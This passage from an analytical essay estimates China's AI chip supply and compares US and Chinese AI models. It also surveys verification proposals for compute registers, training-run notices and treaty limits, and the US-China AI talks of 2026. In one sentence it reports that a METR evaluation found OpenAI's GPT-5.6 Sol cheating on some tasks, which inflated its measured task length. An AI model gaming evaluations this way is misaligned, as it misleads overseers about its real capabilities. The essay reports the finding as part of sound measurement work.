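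2. It multiplied the estimated number of black-market sellers in China by the number of chips each sold, and added chips that bypassed those sellers. This gave 700,000.

The first method depends on the share of smuggling that investigators find. If all the allegations were true, the total would be about 375,000 H100e if investigators had found 80 percent of the trade, and three million if they had found 10 percent. Epoch thinks either rate is possible and based its middle guess of about 25 percent partly on detection rates for tax evasion and corporate fraud.

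Epoch averaged random draws from the two methods, which narrowed the final range. The narrower range is justified only if the methods' errors are largely independent, and Epoch acknowledges that some of the same chips may appear in both. The second method also borrows from CNAS, as Zakaria's estimate does, so the three smuggling estimates are not independent of each other.

Trade statistics provide another check, similar to comparing what a buyer and a seller each report to the UN Register. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024–25, but Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of server exports to China, according to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*. Epoch considers the gap consistent with more than $3 billion of smuggled chips. Servers shipped through a third place such as Hong Kong could produce a similar gap, so the figures alone do not prove smuggling.

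Rented chips are the largest item in Zakaria's total and the least certain. He asked all four major American cloud companies how much of their capacity served Chinese customers, and none would tell him. *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?* could only place the amount between 670,000 and 9 million H100e.

The limits of Zakaria's overall range, 1.8 and 4.8 million, are very close to the sums of the four low ends and the four high ends. All four estimates would have to be badly wrong in the same direction for the true total to reach either limit. If their errors were independent, the range would be roughly 2.2 to 4 million. The errors are probably not fully independent, because all four estimates use the same conversion into H100e, so some extra caution is reasonable.

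Zakaria's colleague Nick Corvino made a separate estimate for ChinaTalk, based on the computing power that China's AI companies would need, and also arrived at about 2.8 million. The two did not share their results until they had finished, but Corvino admits that both could be wrong in ways that happen to cancel out.

China has also published an official figure. A reader of ChinaTalk's article pointed to a speech on a Chinese government website that put the country's AI computing capacity at 1,590,000 petaflops at the end of 2025. A petaflop is 10¹⁵ operations per second. An H100 can perform about one petaflop of 16-bit operations or two of simpler 8-bit operations, so the official figure equals about 1.6 million H100e if it counts 16-bit operations and 0.8 million if it counts 8-bit ones. The higher number is close to Zakaria's estimate of 1.8 million for chips inside China, but without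 a rule for which operations to count, nobody can tell whether the two figures agree.

### Whose chip is it?

If ByteDance, the Chinese owner of TikTok, rents a chip in Malaysia from the American company Oracle, a count by location assigns the chip to Malaysia, a count by ownership to the United States, and a count by use to China.

Institutes publish counts of AI computing capacity by location, by ownership and by use. In Epoch AI's database of chip imports, which counts by location, 72 percent of the capacity added since 2022 ended up in the United States and about 10 percent in China. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* counts by ownership and warns that most frontier developers don't own the chips they use. ChinaTalk counts by use and put China's share of the world's capacity at about 14 percent in April 2026.

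The estimates also changed quickly during 2026. The Russian technology site ServerNews reported that the Institute for Progress (IFP), a Washington think tank, put China's total at 4.6 million H100e in the autumn, of which about 1 million was rented. In November, ChinaTalk's *Remote Access Buys Six Months of AI Lead* used a new model and found that rented chips made up about a fifth of the supply, down from more than a third in April. It put the rented clusters at roughly 1.2 million H100e, which implies a total of around 6 million.

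Some of the increase from 2.8 million is real growth, but the April figure for rented chips was probably too high. ChinaTalk's count of Epoch's data shows that the main sites with Chinese tenants in Malaysia and Indonesia added about 0.7 million H100e between January and October. Subtracting this from 1.2 million leaves about 0.5 million at the start of the year, compared with the 1.0 million ChinaTalk estimated in April.

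Researchers can be more precise about a single building. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* (2026) uses satellite images and a model of the cooling equipment to estimate how much electricity the computers in a Huawei data centre in Inner Mongolia can use. It then calculates how many Huawei chips that would power and their combined computing capacity. Its estimates are 170 megawatts and 81,000 H100e, about 7 percent of the capacity of Colossus 2, SpaceX's data centre in Tennessee.

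Horinger would account for less than 3 percent of China's total computing capacity even by the April estimate, so adding up known sites misses most of it. The Federal Reserve (2026) treats Epoch's figures for Chinese clusters as lower bounds and leaves China out of its chart of planned clusters because it had too little information.

### What a 2.7 percent gap means

Stanford University's annual AI Index for 2026 compared American and Chinese models using scores from Arena, a website where users see two anonymous answers and vote for the better one. In March 2026 the best American model scored 1,503 and the best Chinese model 1,464, according to The Next Web (2026). The difference is 2.7 percent. Stanford wrote that the performance gap had "effectively closed", according to Business Today's *China narrows AI gap with US to near zero* (2026).

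This percentage has little meaning, because the zero point of the scale is arbitrary. If Arena subtracted 1,000 points from every model, the scores would be 503 and 464 and the gap would be 8.4 percent, with no change in the votes. The 39-point difference does have meaning, because on this type of scale it implies that users would prefer the American model about 56 percent of the time. That is a small lead, but many users ask for things that both models do well, so the gap may be larger on hard tasks.

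Other indices combine many tests. Epoch's Capabilities Index puts models that took different tests on a common scale. Epoch AI used it to estimate that Chinese models trail American ones by an average of seven months, with the gap ranging from four to 14 months since 2023. An index from the company Artificial Analysis gave the leading American model 65 points and the leading Chinese one 47 in late November 2026, according to Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat*. Artificial Analysis had recently added tests on which Chinese models do worse, so differences from its earlier scores would reflect the new counting rule as well as changes in the models.

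Test software can matter even more. On 3 September 2026 the ARC Prize Foundation scored OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3, a set of unfamiliar puzzle games. *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* (2026) reports that the model got 62.7 percent with the foundation's standard software and 99.9 percent with software that used OpenAI's own features for managing the model's memory of the game. The first figure is better for comparing models from different companies, but the second is probably closer to what a customer with OpenAI's full product could achieve.

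METR, an American non-profit, measures the length of the tasks a model can complete, based on how long they take a skilled person. In June 2026 it published three results for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol: 11 hours, 71 hours and more than 270 hours. The model had cheated on some tasks, and the result was lowest when METR counted those attempts as failures and highest when it counted them as successes. The highest figure is more than 20 times the lowest, a far larger difference than most estimates of the gap between China and the United States.

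### An American agency tests Chinese models

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the US Commerce Department, evaluates Chinese models and publishes the results. In April 2026 it tested DeepSeek V4 Pro, an open-weight model, meaning that anyone can download the numbers that make it work. CAISI (2026) concluded that the model was about eight months behind the American frontier. CAISI reached this figure in several steps:

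1. It ran the model on rented American servers with the settings DeepSeek recommended. It also reproduced one of DeepSeek's published scores, to rule out a faulty set-up.
2. It tested the model on hacking, software engineering, science, abstract reasoning and mathematics, and gave each subject equal weight.
3. It combined these results with those of other models. The full comparison covered 35 models and 16 sets of tests.
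4. It estimated an ability θ for each model and a difficulty δ for each task, so that the chance of success is 1 / (1 + e^−(θ − δ)). Examiners use the same method to compare students who took different exams.
5. It converted ability into points and looked up when American models had reached the same level.

On CAISI's scale, a model with 400 more points than another has ten times the odds of solving a task. The American model GPT-5.5 had 1,260 points and the Chinese model DeepSeek V4 Pro had 800. The 460-point gap multiplies the odds by about 14, so on a task that DeepSeek V4 Pro solves half the time, GPT-5.5 should succeed about 93 percent of the time.

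DeepSeek had also published its own test results, which suggested that its model was only about two months behind. The table shows some of CAISI's scores, in percent.

| Test | DeepSeek V4 Pro | Opus 4.6 (Anthropic) | GPT-5.5 (OpenAI) |
|---|---|---|---|
| School mathematics (OTIS-AIME) | 97 | 92 | 100 |
| Difficult science questions (GPQA-Diamond) | 90 | 91 | 96 |
| Repairing software (SWE-Bench Verified) | 74 | 79 | 81 |
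| Rewriting programs in another language (PortBench) | 44 | 60 | 78 |
| Abstract puzzles (ARC-AGI-2) | 46 | 63 | 79 |
| Hacking challenges (CTF-Archive-Diamond) | 32 | 46 | 71 |

The models' scores are close on the first three tests and far apart on the last three. An agency could make the overall gap look smaller by adding mathematics tests, or larger by adding hacking tests. CAISI says it committed to its tests before seeing the results. This rules out choosing tests because the Chinese model had failed them, but giving hacking and mathematics equal weight is still a judgement.

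PortBench is secret and access to the ARC-AGI-2 tasks is restricted, so developers can't easily train their models on the answers. But DeepSeek can't repeat the PortBench result, just as China couldn't repeat the Pentagon's warhead estimates. The secrecy is better justified for PortBench than for the warhead estimates. DeepSeek V4 Pro also did badly on the hacking challenges, which CAISI says are public.

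CAISI is not neutral, because it is part of the Commerce Department, which also administers the American export controls on chips and has an interest in showing that they work. It still publishes some results that favour China. In 2025 NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks* reported that DeepSeek's models lagged behind American ones in cost as well as performance, but in 2026 CAISI found DeepSeek's V4 Pro cheaper than a comparable American model on five of seven tests.

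CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) put another Chinese model at the level of an American model released about six months earlier. In hacking, the gap was about four months. CAISI used a prompt from the developer for the mathematics tests, and noted that scores were 5 to 10 percent lower without it. The report is dated 8 July but gives the developer's market value on 17 July, which shows how hard it can be to know which version of a document one is reading.

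Britain's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) made a similar comparison in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, which found that GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro matched the hacking skills of closed models released four to seven months earlier. Through most of 2025 the gap between open and closed models had been six to ten months. This is a useful check on CAISI's figures, although it compares open and closed models, not countries. If Chinese companies stopped releasing their best models for download, the gap would appear to widen even if China had not fallen further behind.

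The two agencies also jointly tested Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot. They found that it did better than GLM-5.2 at hacking but trailed the leading American models by a wide margin, according to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*. Agreement between two close allies might not persuade a Chinese official, but China or a neutral country could download the open models and repeat any of the public tests. The American side of the comparison would be much harder to repeat, because CAISI's July capability tests used versions of Mythos Preview, Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 that had some safeguards switched off and aren't available to the public.

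### Declarations required by law

The European Union's AI Act requires a notification similar to an arms control declaration. A company that trains a general-purpose model with more than 10²⁵ FLOP and wants to sell it in the EU must notify the European Commission within two weeks of meeting the threshold or learning that it will. This applies to American and Chinese companies too. The Commission can demand documents and fine companies that fail to comply.

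Companies can estimate training compute by multiplying the number of parameters a model uses at a time by the number of tokens (words or word fragments) in its training data, then by six. A model with 100 billion active parameters and 15 trillion training tokens would need 9 × 10²⁴ FLOP, which is below the threshold. With 20 trillion tokens, it would need 1.2 × 10²⁵ FLOP, and the company would have to report it. Anyone can count the parameters of an open-weight model, but outsiders usually have to trust the developer on the amount of data.

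The threshold is too low to be of much use for comparing countries. If Horinger's chips worked together at 40 percent of their rated 16-bit speed, they could reach 10²⁵ FLOP in about four days. The law requires the Commission to publish a list of the models above the threshold, but the list need not show whether a model is just above it or a hundred times over it. The list also doesn't cover models that a company or an army uses only outside the EU.

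An American rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 may produce better data on China. According to ChinaTalk, it requires a licence to supply chips to any data centre abroad that gives Chinese companies access to the equivalent of more than about 760 H100s. Data centres also have to answer questions about their customers. If the Commerce Department enforces the rule, it should learn much of what ChinaTalk had to guess about rented chips.

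Other people may not see those figures, though they sometimes become public. On the day the rule took effect, the House of Representatives disclosed that ByteDance and Alibaba had sought 1.12 million H200 chips for data centres in South-East Asia. The rule also gives companies more reason to hide what they rent than they had when renting was legal. It does not yet cover data centres inside the United States, so a Chinese company renting chips in Virginia would not appear in the licence records.

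### Why chips and capability drift apart

IFP estimates that the United States has about 16 times as much computing capacity for training as China, but that its models are only about 6.5 months ahead. If these estimates are right, someone who knew only the number of chips would expect a much larger American lead. Twentieth-century tank counts had a similar weakness, which net assessment tried to correct. There are at least four reasons why the American lead in AI models is smaller than the chip count suggests.

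Developers keep finding ways to train equally good models with less compute. Suppose, for illustration, that the compute needed for a given test score falls by two-thirds each year. A model that takes 10²⁵ FLOP to train today could then be matched two years later with about 1.1 × 10²⁴ FLOP, far below the EU's threshold. These methods also spread between countries through published papers and people who change jobs.

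Models can also use more compute when they answer a question, which often improves their results but isn't counted in training compute. CAISI limited how much text each model could generate per task, because otherwise a developer could raise its model's score by letting it generate more. A large stock of chips may matter more for how many copies of a model a country can run than for how good its best model is.

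The most disputed explanation for how close Chinese developers stay to American ones is distillation, in which a developer trains its model on the outputs of a better one. IFP calculated that the American advantage in training compute would amount to a lead of about 13 months without distillation, and that distillation cuts that lead by roughly half (Heffernan, *United States vs China*, 2026). Anthropic, which competes with Chinese developers, argues that they stay close through talent, loopholes in the export controls and large-scale distillation. Moonshot denies that distillation explains the gains in Kimi K3 and credits changes to the model's design (VOA, *US curbs on overseas computing could delay flagship Chinese SI models*, 2026).

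Someone who stole a model's weights would need no training compute to obtain its abilities. But running a copied or distilled model for millions of users takes a lot of chips, so chip counts would still matter.

Finally, CAISI's eight-month figure for DeepSeek compares only publicly released models, and companies keep some models private. If an American company uses a new model internally for three months before releasing it, the real gap at the frontier could be up to 11 months. An unreleased Chinese model would narrow that gap. Outsiders might notice the data centre where a company trained such a model, but they would have no test scores for it.

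Chips and capability are still linked, but less closely than a simple count suggests. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute* explains part of the discrepancy, since most AI chips probably do work other than training or running frontier models. ChinaTalk tried to correct for this by counting only clusters of more than 2,000 chips, which raised the rented share of China's supply from a fifth to a third. Rented chips are also often newer than those Chinese companies own. An analysis by Will DePue, a former OpenAI employee, found signs that developers had trained six leading Chinese models on Nvidia's Blackwell chips, which Chinese companies can get only by renting or smuggling.

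The new American rule may show how much these chips matter. Zhipu, the developer of GLM-5.2, had planned to release its next major model in November 2026 but was running late, and one source told Reuters that the rule could delay it into 2027. Tom's Hardware reported that the gap might grow to nine months. American companies have tightened their defences against distillation in the same period, so a wider gap alone would not show which change caused it. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution told VOA that anti-distillation measures should affect updates to existing models first, while the loss of rented chips should mainly hold back the next generation. If he is right, the kind of release that is delayed would help identify the cause.

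## Proposals for governments to exchange AI data

The United States and China agreed in 2026 to set up a channel for warning each other about serious AI incidents, and American officials expect the two sides to compare methods for testing models. Neither government has announced that it will tell the other how many chips it has or what it trains on them. Researchers have proposed several ways to share this information. The least demanding would need little more than a published total, while the most demanding would put inspectors in data centres and ban large training runs.

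### From published totals to inspected limits

| Proposal | Who reports | What | How often | Who checks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Voluntary public indicators | Governments | National totals, such as computing capacity | Yearly | Outside institutes |
| Exchange of methods and incident notices | Government experts | Ways of testing models, and warnings | Regular meetings, plus urgent notices | Nobody |
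| Register of chips or data centres | Chip owners, through their governments | Chips held or computation performed | Quarterly | National agencies and an international one |
| Advance notice of training runs | Developers, cloud companies and data centres | Every run above a threshold | Before each run | A joint secretariat |
| Inspected limits | Governments and data centres | Location and use of chips | Continuously | Inspectors and intelligence agencies |

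The intervals for the public indicators and the register are only illustrations.

China has already published its total AI computing capacity, which is something like a voluntary indicator, but it has not published the rule for calculating that total. A government that wanted foreigners to believe its total could publish it every year with the counting rule, so that institutes could compare the trend with their own estimates.

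In a Brookings Institution article, *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks*, MacCarthy and Schonander (2026) propose that technical experts from both governments meet regularly to share how they test models for three dangers: help with hacking, help with biological, chemical or nuclear weapons, and errors that could wreck critical infrastructure. The experts might also contact each other between meetings when something urgent happened. The exchange would not need verification because neither side would have to prove anything.

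A register would require actual figures. *Keep the Future Human* (2023), by the physicist Anthony Aguirre, proposes an international agency modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency. Custodians of AI hardware would report computation totals to their own governments and to the agency. Later, the hardware would send its totals directly to the agency, which would make them harder to falsify. Aguirre wants the agency to later set limits as well, but governments could adopt only the reporting.

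Daley describes an agreement in which the United States and China would declare training runs above a certain size in advance. Failing to declare one would be a violation, but declared runs could be any size. Developers and data centres would keep records that are hard to alter without detection. A secretariat run by both governments would compare these records with lists of chips and could ask for access if it found a discrepancy. The agreement resembles the Vienna Document's requirement of 42 days' notice for large exercises, but adds a body to check the records.

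The most detailed proposal for limits comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American non-profit that expects superintelligence, AI far more capable than humans, to cause human extinction if developers build it with anything like current methods. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, provide a full draft treaty. An earlier draft, *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (2023), had pursued the same aim. The 2025 draft sorts training runs by size:

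- Runs below 10²² FLOP need no approval.
- Runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP need approval and monitoring.
- Runs above 10²⁴ FLOP are illegal, as is further training of an existing model with more than 10²³ FLOP.

These limits are strict. Training DeepSeek-R1, the Chinese model that caused alarm in January 2025, took about 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP, four times the legal maximum.

The draft also requires any group of chips with more computing capacity than 16 H100s to be in a monitored facility. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025. They would reach 10²² FLOP in about a week at their full rated 16-bit speed, but would need two years to reach 10²⁴. Somebody with an unmonitored group of chips could therefore secretly complete a run large enough to need approval, but would struggle to complete one large enough to be banned.

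The United States and China would initially be the only members of the council that governs the treaty. The council must approve challenge inspections by consensus, so the text, read literally, lets either country block a challenge inspection of its own territory. Hosts could also refuse such inspections under the CFE Treaty, but Scher and colleagues think a single violation of this treaty could be fatal, which would make the stakes higher.

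They would also restrict research, because more efficient training methods would soon make the limits outdated. If the compute needed for a given capability falls by a factor of three each year, as an estimate they cite suggests, the 16-chip limit would have to fall below one chip within three years. They acknowledge that governments currently lack the will to sign such a treaty and that verifying it could leak sensitive information.

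### A declaration for one data centre

Suppose a government declares a data centre with 10,000 H100 chips and a 14-megawatt power supply, and states that no training run there used more than 10²⁵ FLOP in the past 90 days. The power figure assumes 1.4 kilowatts per chip, including its share of the power used by servers and cooling.

An inspector can start by calculating the most computation the site could have done. An H100 performs up to 9.89 × 10¹⁴ 16-bit operations per second, and 90 days have about 7.8 million seconds:

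10,000 × 9.89 × 10¹⁴ × 7.8 × 10⁶ ≈ 7.7 × 10²⁵ FLOP

The chips are about twice as fast with 8-bit numbers. The treaty draft counts the operations performed or their 16-bit equivalent, whichever is higher, so its ceiling for this site would be about 1.5 × 10²⁶ operations. If the chips averaged a more realistic 40 percent of their 16-bit speed, the total would be 3.1 × 10²⁵.

All three results are above 10²⁵ FLOP, so counting chips cannot confirm the declaration. At 40 percent of full speed, the operator could have reached 10²⁵ FLOP in 29 days and spent the rest of the period serving customers.

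The electricity meter reading would narrow the estimate slightly. The site would use about 30 million kilowatt-hours if it ran at full power for 90 days. If the meter showed 18 million, the 16-bit ceiling would drop by 40 percent to about 4.6 × 10²⁵. The inspector would have to allow some margin, because chips running below full power can do more work per kilowatt-hour. The ceiling would still be far above the declared figure.

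To get further, the inspector has to find out how the operator used the chips:

| Check | What it could confirm | What else it would reveal |
|---|---|---|
| Count the chips and note their models | The most the site could have done | Where the operator got them, including any smuggled chips |
| Read the electricity meter | Roughly how busy the site was | Power cuts and idle capacity |
| Trace the network cables | How many chips could work on one run | How the operator designs its clusters |
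| Read the usage logs | The length of each run and the chips it used | The timetable of the developer's experiments |
| Examine the training software | Whether the logs match the work | The developer's methods |

A register would need only the first check and perhaps the second. Inspectors would normally need the logs to verify notices of training runs or limits on those runs, and the logs contain much more valuable secrets.

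In some cases the cables would be enough to show that the declaration was true, regardless of what the logs recorded. If the cables divided the site into groups of 500 chips that could not work together, no group could exceed 7.7 × 10²⁴ operations in 90 days, even with 8-bit numbers. But a company training frontier models would have little reason to build its data centre that way.

### Telling military from civilian use

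An inspector could know the size of every training run without knowing what the models were for. Vaynman and Volpe argue that two properties of a technology affect whether states can agree to control it. Distinguishability is how easily an outsider can tell military from civilian use. When the two are hard to tell apart, a state needs closer monitoring to detect cheating. Integration is how widely the armed forces and the civilian economy use the technology. An inspector might see more unrelated secrets when the technology is widely used. Vaynman and Volpe tested this on 24 technologies, and the combinations below include some of them.

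| | Few uses | Many uses across the armed forces and the economy |
|---|---|---|
| **Military use easy to tell apart** | Long-range missiles: few technical obstacles | Warships and armoured vehicles: satellites or restricted inspections |
| **Military use hard to tell apart** | Nuclear fuel production: intrusive inspections | Cyber weapons and satellites: almost no agreements |

A plant that enriches uranium for power stations can also enrich it for bombs, so satellites aren't enough to check how it is used. Governments accepted inspectors because inspecting a nuclear plant reveals little else about a country's armed forces. In 1967 West German officials worried that Soviet inspectors would steal industrial secrets, but they saw that inspections could convince Moscow that West Germany wasn't building a bomb, and so make an attack less likely.

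In talks on anti-satellite weapons, a ban would have required inspections because many ordinary spacecraft could also attack a satellite. The Reagan administration told Congress in 1984 that the information revealed by inspections could create "an unacceptable risk". Vaynman and Volpe call this combination of problems the "dead zone" and expect AI to fall into it. Military and civilian AI systems will probably look alike from the outside, and an inspector who examined their code might learn about many other weapons and products.

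Data centres seem to have the same problem, since a cluster can switch between civilian and military work with no visible change to the building.

But a register that counts both military and civilian chips only has to distinguish large AI data centres from other buildings, which is much easier than distinguishing military chips from civilian ones. This would move data centres closer in the table to warships, for which governments relied on their own intelligence or on inspections with limited access. The argument extends Vaynman and Volpe's theory but doesn't follow their own conclusion about AI, and it doesn't help with a treaty that limits only military AI.

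Vaynman and Volpe suggest regulating behaviour instead of capabilities when a technology is in the dead zone. A government might, for example, promise not to use AI in a certain way while keeping its systems' capabilities secret. But others may discover a violation only after it has caused harm.

### How better monitoring could make agreement harder

One might expect such problems to shrink as monitoring improves. Daley argues that they could grow, because the methods that detect a secret training run can also extract secrets from harmless-looking data. A series of reports on total chip use might reveal how often a developer runs experiments, and a record of failures might reveal how reliable a country's computing infrastructure is. He describes a feedback loop:

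1. A government fears what its rival could infer from the data, so it discloses less.
2. The rival becomes less certain that the government is complying.
3. Domestic opponents of the agreement use this uncertainty to demand stricter proof.
4. Stricter proof requires more intrusive monitoring, which increases the original fear.

During the Cold War, opponents of a complete nuclear test ban pointed out that a country could muffle an explosion by setting it off in a huge underground cavity. This was physically possible, but estimates of how easily a country could do it in secret depended on uncertain assumptions about geology and construction. Opponents chose the assumptions most favourable to cheating, while supporters emphasised how hard it would be to hide a test this way.

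Daley argues convincingly that better monitoring can narrow the room for agreement, but does not show that it usually will. In Coe and Vaynman's terms, better analysis reduces both the openness a rival needs to detect cheating and the openness a government can safely allow, so the outcome depends on which falls further. Rivals will also use AI to analyse satellite images and company reports with or without an agreement. A national chip total probably adds little to what they can learn that way, while detailed usage logs could add a great deal.

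Daley's main remedy is monitoring designed to show whether a country is complying without exposing its secrets. Chips might use cryptography to prove that a training run stayed below the threshold without revealing how the developer trained the model. The inspected country should be able to check what the monitors collected and kept. Researchers have measured and reduced leaks of sensitive information in six narrow tasks, but nobody has shown that this would work across a whole agreement against a hostile government.

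The frequency of reports creates another conflict. If an agreement is meant to give warning, governments have to detect an illegal training run before somebody finishes the model and copies it. The data centre in the example could reach 10²⁵ FLOP in 29 days, so a quarterly report might arrive two months late. Continuous reports would be fast enough, but they would also reveal the developer's timetable.

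### The scientists who tested a treaty in advance

Daley's most useful precedent is the Group of Scientific Experts, which began meeting in Geneva in 1976, when governments were not yet close to a complete test ban, to work out how countries could jointly detect nuclear tests. The scientists agreed on how to record and share seismic data, then tested the system in large international trials starting in 1984. Negotiators built many of the group's ideas into the verification system of the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty of 1996.

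The group gave governments shared evidence about what instruments could detect before there was a treaty to argue over. It could not supply the political will, and the treaty has still not entered into force. Its work took two decades, which Daley considers far too slow for AI. He proposes short rounds of testing, which might begin as separate national or unofficial exercises.

In a trial, a data centre operator could train several models of different sizes, and a monitoring team could estimate the size of the largest training run from power data alone, then with the network plan added, then with the logs as well. Another team would receive the same data and try to work out the operator's secrets. The results would show how much each additional piece of information improves certainty and how much it reveals about those secrets.

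The seismologists had a big advantage because they could practise on thousands of harmless earthquakes, whereas a realistic AI trial needs data from someone's expensive chips. Early trials might use old models or university clusters, although the results would be less informative about the largest commercial sites.

### Can anyone count AI?

In *Artificial Intelligence Arms Control Would be a Disastrous Mistake*, Dodge and Hochberg (2026) reject attempts to count and cap AI as a "category error", because AI is a general-purpose technology and countries compete over the industries behind it. They argue that computing time, model weights, engineers and electricity are what matter, and that "none of these are amenable to inspections or ceilings". They disclose that the AI model Claude largely wrote the section containing this argument and that its ideas came from a conversation between Claude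 and one of them. The National Institute for Public Policy published two nearly identical versions of the article.

The argument that AI can't be counted as weapons can is strongest for model weights and talent. The same model can write a legal document and help with a cyberattack, and no inspector could tell from a list of equipment which it was being used for. But the argument is too sweeping for chips and electricity, which people count all the time. The policy that Dodge and Hochberg prefer, denying advanced hardware to China and its partners, depends on counting chips. They want controls to cover "the chips already in the wild", and the American government can't enforce those controls without knowing roughly where the chips are.

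They also expect China to cheat while American law forces the United States to comply. This is a serious objection to limits but a weaker one to a register, because the United States could keep building data centres even if China's figures were false. The United States would still have given accurate figures in return for false ones, but listed American companies and outside institutes already publish much of that information.

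Their historical example supports the same distinction. They write that other governments knew Germany was violating the Treaty of Versailles but lacked the will to stop it. Better information could not have made up for that lack of will. A register does not face this problem because it sets no limits to enforce.

Hidden chips also matter much more when a register is used to enforce a limit than when it is used to follow trends. Suppose China had the 2.8 million H100-equivalents that ChinaTalk estimated in April 2026 and left 5 percent of them out of its declaration. The omission would hardly affect a comparison of national capacity. But the missing 140,000 H100-equivalents, running together at 40 percent of their rated speed, could exceed the draft treaty's limit of 10²⁴ FLOP in about five hours. This is why Scher and colleagues consider voluntary declarations inadequate for their purpose.

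### Should governments start with something smaller?

MacCarthy and Schonander think that each side should use the official dialogue to explain what it does about a danger, not to negotiate, and that neither should make its own safety measures conditional on the other's. They want to keep export controls, Chinese access to American models and restrictions on open models off the agenda, since any of these could turn a technical meeting into a trade dispute.

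Their advice creates a problem for a chip register, because an honest Chinese declaration would include chips smuggled in despite American export controls. Even a single total could help American officials estimate how many chips were smuggled, and a list of sites would help them find the smugglers, so China would have good reason to leave those chips out. A register probably can't stay separate from export controls unless the United States promises not to use it for enforcement, and China might not believe that promise.

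A technical exchange would avoid this, but it wouldn't tell either government how far ahead the other was. It could still make it easier to exchange figures later. If both sides agreed on how to run a hacking test and count failed attempts, they could later compare scores without first arguing about definitions. The CFE negotiators did something similar when they defined artillery and exchanged trial figures for it before agreeing on the rest of the treaty.

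### Why would the leader disclose anything?

Daley's agreement on advance notice assumes that both countries value warning more than secrecy. If a temporary lead in AI could become permanent, the leader would lose part of its advantage by announcing its largest training runs, and Daley sees no reason for it to take part. Limits would appeal to the leader even less, since they would stop it from using its lead. Scher and colleagues admit that their treaty would cost the United States its lead. They think avoiding extinction justifies that loss, but a government that doesn't share their fear has little reason to agree.

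The objection is weaker for a register of existing chips. The United States has far more computing capacity than China, and China already knows that. American officials could use an accurate Chinese total to judge how well their export controls were working, so the United States might well learn more from the exchange than it revealed. China would then be the reluctant side. Britain refused inspections between the world wars mainly to conceal shortages, and a government that is behind in chips may refuse for the same reason.

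The United States and China might value warning more if they became less sure who was ahead or whether a lead would last. Daley regards this uncertainty as the most favourable condition for an agreement, but no one can tell whether the two governments see their situation as uncertain.

### Figures that belong to companies

Unlike tanks, which armies own, most of the chips in an AI register belong to companies, which also know how the chips are used. Daley's proposal would therefore make each government responsible for binding its own companies through national law.

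Private ownership is a practical difficulty for a register, but it doesn't rule one out. Vaynman and Volpe note that industry pushed for limits on inspections to protect trade secrets during the negotiations on the Chemical Weapons Convention. States still reached an agreement that includes inspectors. The European Union already requires companies to report large training runs.

Companies can more reasonably object to their government sharing what they report with other governments. An American developer may trust its own government with its chip numbers but not want them passed to China, where competitors might see them. National totals would protect the developer better than site-by-site figures, though they protect less when one company dominates. Huawei makes most of China's domestic AI chips, so an official total for those chips would come close to revealing Huawei's output.

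A limit would affect companies much more than a register would. They would have to show inspectors how they use their chips and might have to abandon products, whereas a register would mostly require them to do paperwork and give up some secrecy.

### The American and Chinese talks in 2026

Official talks have so far stayed close to what MacCarthy and Schonander recommend. After Trump and Xi met in Beijing in May 2026, a Chinese foreign ministry spokesman confirmed that they had agreed to hold a government dialogue on AI. An earlier meeting, in Geneva in May 2024, went badly because the United States sent technical experts while China sent political and foreign policy officials, and the discussion drifted into politics and trade.

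China Daily's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026) reported that negotiators discussed AI again at trade consultations in September. Later that month Trump and Xi agreed to set up an AI safety channel, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026). The White House said they had also agreed to call the technology "super intelligence". *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel* (Stan, 2026) reported that the next exchange was due by November.

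Shortly before the presidents met again, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the dialogue would include testing methods and a direct channel for alerts about serious incidents, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Sputnik's *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026) reports, in its account of his speech, that the two governments were still setting up the channel.

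Trump and Xi met for about an hour in Shenzhen on 19 November, three days after the United States tightened its rules on renting chips to Chinese companies. Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed that no major military operation should begin without human involvement, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. The Chinese account in Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026) is less specific. In it, Xi calls for more coordination on AI safety risks and for AI to remain under human control.

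This is a rule about behaviour, the kind that Vaynman and Volpe recommend for technologies in the dead zone. The two governments can follow it without disclosing any figures, but they cannot easily check each other's compliance.

So the presidents did discuss AI in November. It is unclear whether their officials also held the separate exchange due by then, whether the alert channel is working, and which incidents count as serious. If each government defines "serious" for itself, it could keep an embarrassing incident quiet without breaking the agreement, much as Russia kept observers away by deciding where one exercise ended and another began. Trump and Xi are expected to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in December, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*.
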